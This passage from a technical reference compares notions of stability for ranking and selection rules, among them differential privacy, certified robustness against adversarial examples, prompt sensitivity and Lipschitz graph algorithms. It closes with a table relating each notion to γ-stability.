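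Unlike a Lipschitz condition, a privacy guarantee still holds after a later discontinuous step, such as sorting. If an engineer trains a model privately and an employer sorts by its scores, changing one training record hardly changes the probability of any sorted list. This follows from the data processing inequality. But the guarantee concerns probabilities before the model is trained. Once the scores exist, a tiny change in them can still reverse the order.

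Goldberg and colleagues show that even a private decision rule can change its output abruptly when a score barely changes. Their counterexample is a rule that chooses between two groups, such as candidates 1 to 10 and candidates 11 to 20, and looks at only one review score. If the score is above 1/2, the rule tosses a biased coin that favours the first group. Otherwise, it tosses one that favours the second. For ε = 0.1, the favoured group wins with probability 0.525 and the other with probability 0.475. The ratio of these probabilities is e^0.1, so the rule is private. But raising the score from 0.4999 to 0.5001 changes the chances of all 20 candidates by 0.05 each, a total change of 1 for a score change of 0.0002. Moving the two scores closer to 1/2 makes the ratio of the total change in chances to the change in score arbitrarily large.

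The rule passes the test because differential privacy allows the same change in the outcome whether a score moves by 0.0002 or from 0 to 1. This suits privacy, which requires protecting a whole record, but not training noise, which usually moves every candidate's predictions a little. If a rule is 0.1-private for changes to one candidate's row, it is only guaranteed to be 3-private for changes to 30 rows. Any probability may then change by up to 0.91, even if each row changes only slightly.

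Stable rules need not be private either. Goldberg and colleagues note that a rule can hold everyone's chances fixed and still reveal the data. With four candidates and two places, a funder might toss a coin between {1, 2} and {3, 4} for one set of reviews, and between {1, 3} and {2, 4} for another. Every candidate has a chance of 1/2 in both cases, but the winning pair reveals which reviews the funder had. Uncertainty-aware ranking isn't private for any ε. If A is certainly unqualified and B certainly qualified, A never comes first. Raising A's probability of being qualified to 0.01 gives her a 0.005 chance of coming first, but privacy would cap that chance at a finite multiple of her earlier one, which was 0.

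Metric differential privacy removes the jumps by limiting how much probabilities can change according to how far apart the inputs are. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the probability of any outcome may differ by a factor of at most e^(εd). Goldberg and colleagues prove that a rule for choosing k candidates with this property is L-smooth with L at most εk. A similar calculation for rankings, made for this reference, takes d to be the L1 distance between two prediction matrices. No probability then changes by more than (e^(εd) − 1)/(e^(εd) + 1), which is at most εd/2, so the rule is γ-stable with γ = ε/2.

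A funder that relies on metric privacy alone to guarantee L-smoothness has to set ε at L/k or below. Known lower bounds for private selection then make its worst-case regret larger than necessary by a factor of about k·log(n/k), which is about 23 for 100 candidates and 10 places, ignoring constants. Much of this loss comes from the general argument rather than the rules themselves. Top-k softmax also satisfies metric privacy, but analyzing its selection probabilities directly avoids the extra factor of k.

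### From input to prediction

An accurate model can give a different answer after a change to the input that nobody would notice. In 2013 and 2014, groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently computed tiny changes to pictures that made a classifier give the wrong label. Szegedy's group named the altered pictures adversarial examples. The group also multiplied the Lipschitz bounds of the network's layers and got a very large number, which helps to explain how two almost identical pictures can receive very different scores.

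Brau and colleagues tested a standard network, ResNet-56, on a small picture from CIFAR-10. The network's score for the winning label led the next by a seemingly comfortable 10.2, but a change to the picture with a Euclidean length of about 0.07 erased that lead. Spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 colour values, the change is about a third of one brightness step per value, on a scale of 0 to 255. They add that such changes rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Adversarial examples are therefore evidence about the worst case, and a network that has them may still cope well with ordinary noise.

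Engineers have two main ways to prove that a label can't change within some distance of a given input. The first is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant L. If the winning label leads by a margin M, no change shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

can alter the label. The √2 is there because one score can fall while another rises, as in the inflated argmax. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.34, the label is safe within a distance of 0.24.

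An ordinary network has a Lipschitz constant too, but the easy estimate multiplies the constants of its layers and can quickly grow too large to be useful. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.2 each give a product of about 9,100. Designers therefore limit each layer's constant to at most 1, for example by using matrices that rotate their inputs without stretching them, and then train the network to produce large margins. Standard attention, the main mechanism in most language models, can't be limited this way because it multiplies parts of the input by each other and has no finite constant. Some modified versions do, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for image networks.

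The second method, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. If a share p of the noisy copies would get the winning label, moving the input by a distance of less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can't change the vote, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.64.

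Smoothing is similar to stable ranking. It adds noise before a sharp step so that the probability of each result changes gradually, by at most about 0.40/σ times the change in the input, the same factor as for Thurstone ranking. But smoothing then takes a majority vote, which is another sharp step, whereas a stable ranking rule draws its outcome at random according to the probabilities.

The table gives some of the strongest published results from 2025 and 2026. The Lipschitz results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose largest network has 2 billion parameters. The smoothing results come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which uses an existing method with a fixed noise level as a baseline. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the model's label is correct and provably can't change within the stated distance.

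| Method | Pictures | Distance | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz network | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| Lipschitz network | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz network | ImageNet | 1.00 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 1.00 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

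ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 1 amounts to changing every colour value by only about two thirds of a brightness step. So for about half of the pictures, even the best methods can't rule out that an invisible change would alter the prediction.

Smoothing looks better at a distance of 1, but the results aren't directly comparable because it used large models that others had already trained, and its guarantee holds only with high probability (99.9% in these tests). It is also slow. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 noisy copies, whereas a Lipschitz network needs a single pass. Each noise level also limits the distance that smoothing can certify. On ImageNet, noise of 0.5 certified no pictures at a distance of 2. Sun and colleagues' own method, which chooses the noise separately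 for each picture, certified 17.0% at that distance but lowered the figure at a distance of 1 to 48.0%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula and reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. The formula treats part of the network as linear near the input, so its certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is.

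A mathematical certificate can also fail on a real computer, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic while the network rounds its numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports cases where a certified label changed. The remedy is to keep the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and add a separate bound on the rounding error. The result has the same form as (γ, α)-approximate stability, with the rounding bound in place of α.

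All these certificates differ from γ-stability in an important way. They cover the area around one input, not every possible input, because a classifier that ever changes its label has to jump somewhere. Near that point the certified distance shrinks to zero, so a certificate, like a large lead in a sorted list, reassures only the clear cases. Nor does it show that the label is right. (Individual fairness concerns the same link, but compares two people instead of two versions of one file.)

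### Rewording a prompt

When an employer uses a language model, the input includes the employer's instructions as well as the CV. Two sets of instructions with the same meaning can produce different answers for the same CV. To an applicant, this variation is much like training noise, since the wording has nothing to do with her.

Measurements of how much rewording a prompt matters vary widely. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a study of over 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, in which rewording the instructions changed the models' scores and ranking. It also reports a gap of 45 points between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. For a more recent model, Mistral Large 4, *AlienBench* (2026) compared six wordings of a request to imagine a creature from another planet. Its average novelty score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97, but each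 new wording had only ten responses, so chance explains some of the range.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no such effect. In its tests, models choose whether to deal first with a living being or an object. A separate model reworded 285 of these questions, and 262 of the rewordings passed a check that the meaning was unchanged. Across four models, the share of answers that put the living being first did not shift reliably. This is good evidence that the average tendency is robust, but weaker evidence about single answers. The average can stay the same if rewording flips some answers in each direction, just as a model's accuracy can stay the same when retraining changes which mistakes it makes.

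*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how small changes to a prompt alter the joint effects of its words in 50 open models. These effects often changed a great deal even when the answer didn't. Supervised fine-tuning, larger size, dense architectures and worked examples in the prompt all reduced this sensitivity. But larger size doesn't reliably help, since in the Llama-2 family the variation in scores across wordings rose slightly from the smallest model to the largest.

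*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) explains the effect with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in a model's output as the output's rate of change times the change in the input. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on that rate. Margins seem to matter too, since *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites evidence that answers are more stable when the model is more confident. An employer can treat wordings like seeds by scoring each CV under several wordings and averaging the scores.

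People can also write prompts to make a model misbehave. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is still difficult to prove a whole system safe against such prompts.

### From prediction to decision

L-smooth selection is the concept most similar to γ-stability at this link. Older research concerns rankings produced by a published formula, such as university league tables. The publisher gives each attribute a weight and sorts by the weighted sum. Because the weights are partly a matter of taste, readers may want to know whether slightly different weights would give the same order.

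Suppose an employer scores applicants on a test and on experience. Applicant A has 80 points on the test and 60 for experience, and applicant B has 70 and 75. If the test has weight w and experience has weight 1 − w, A's total is 60 + 20w and B's is 75 − 5w. A is therefore ahead when w is above 0.6. The usual measure of stability is the share of possible weights that give exactly the published ranking. The ranking "A, then B" has a stability of 0.4 over all weights, or 0.5 if the employer considers only weights between 0.5 and 0.7 reasonable.

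This measure describes one published ranking, not a rule, and it averages over weights instead of taking the worst case. A ranking can score 0.99 even when a small change in the employer's weight would cause a reversal. Chen and Jagadish generalise the measure so that a changed ranking can earn partial credit according to its distance from the published one. A computer can estimate the result by drawing weights at random, sorting the items for each draw and averaging. For many distance measures, the number of draws needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the list.

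Campbell and Moskovitch change the data instead of the weights. A user states which changes to an item are reasonable, such as a few more or fewer publications, and how many places the item may move. The item's local stability is the share of those reasonable changes for which neither the change nor any smaller one would move the item too far. Computing this exactly is hard in general, so they estimate it by sampling. Their method needs only the resulting ranking, so it also works when a machine-learning model produces the scores. In one ranking of basketball players, it suggested that the model had overfitted Joel Embiid and placed him too high. The method changes one item at a time and holds the others fixed, which is a best case because retraining changes every item's score at once.

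Algorithms that choose pairs or routes in a network have the same problem. *Pointwise Lipschitz Continuous Graph Algorithms via Proximal Gradient Trajectory Analysis* (Liu, Velegkas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of matching suppliers to customers. Each possible pair has a weight that measures how much the two would gain, and the aim is to maximise the total. A small change in demand shouldn't reassign half the suppliers, because switching partners is expensive.

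Some work on matching algorithms builds on a definition by Kumabe and Yoshida. An algorithm has a pointwise Lipschitz constant C if a small total change δ in the weights alters at most C·δ pairs on average, when the random draws before and after the change are coupled to minimize that average. A ranking is a matching between candidates and positions, so this definition can be compared directly with γ-stability. The chance that a candidate gets a particular position can't change by more than the expected number of changed pairs, so the limit on pairs is stricter than a sup-norm limit with the same constant.

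Such algorithms usually work in two stages. The first solves an easier problem in which a supplier can be split between several customers, and adds a penalty that makes the best solution change gradually with the weights. In the simplest version of the argument, with a penalty of strength Λ, changing the weights by δ moves this solution by at most δ/Λ. The penalty has the same role as the temperature in entropy regularisation. The second stage randomly rounds the fractions to whole pairs.

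Stability again comes with a weaker guarantee of accuracy. For suppliers and customers, the method guarantees only slightly less than half of the best possible total, although it may do better in practice. Liu and colleagues also study how to split a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight. They prove that no algorithm of similar accuracy can be more stable than theirs by more than a constant factor. The constant C also depends on the input. For matching, their limit grows without bound as the smallest weight approaches zero, so it doesn't provide a single γ for all inputs.

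The word "smooth" has yet another meaning in research on algorithms with predictions, which use a forecast to make choices before the facts are known. An algorithm is smooth in this sense if the quality of its result falls gradually as the forecast gets worse. In a standard example, a skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for 10, and has a forecast of how many days she will ski. If she buys when the forecast is at least 10 days and otherwise rents, she never pays more than the lowest possible cost plus the error in the forecast. If the forecast is 12 days and she skis only 7, she pays 10 instead of 7, and the excess of 3 is less than the forecast error of 5.

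A small change in the forecast can reverse the skier's decision, even though her cost is well behaved. She rents if the forecast is 9.9 days and buys if it is 10.1. If she skis for 10 days, both choices cost 10, so the jump doesn't matter to her. Similarly, an employer sorting applicants loses little when two nearly tied candidates change places. Smoothness in this sense protects the person making the decision, while γ-stability protects the people the decision is about.

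The table compares these notions with γ-stability. The last column shows whether a system with the property must also have a γ-stable decision rule.

| Notion | What changes | What it measures | Worst case or average | Implies γ-stability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-stability | The predictions, by any amount | Largest change in any rank probability | Worst case | – |
| Uniform algorithmic stability | One training example | Change in the loss on any case | Worst case, averaged over seeds | No |
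| Differential privacy | One record, by any amount | Ratio of the probabilities of each outcome | Worst case | No |
| Metric differential privacy of the decision rule | The predictions, by any amount | The same ratio, scaled by the size of the change | Worst case | Yes, with γ = ε/2 |
| Certified robustness | One input, within a fixed distance | Whether the label stays the same | Worst case near that input | No |
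| Prompt sensitivity | The wording of the instructions | Change in answers or scores | Usually an average over the wordings tried | No |
| Stability under changed weights | The scoring formula | Share of weights that keep the ranking, or average distance from it | Average | No |
| Local stability | One item's data | Share of reasonable changes that are safe | Average | No |
| Pointwise Lipschitz algorithms | The weights, by a small amount | Expected number of changed pairs | Worst case near one input | Only if one constant covers all inputs |
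| Smoothness with predictions | The forecast | Loss in the quality of the result | Worst case | No |
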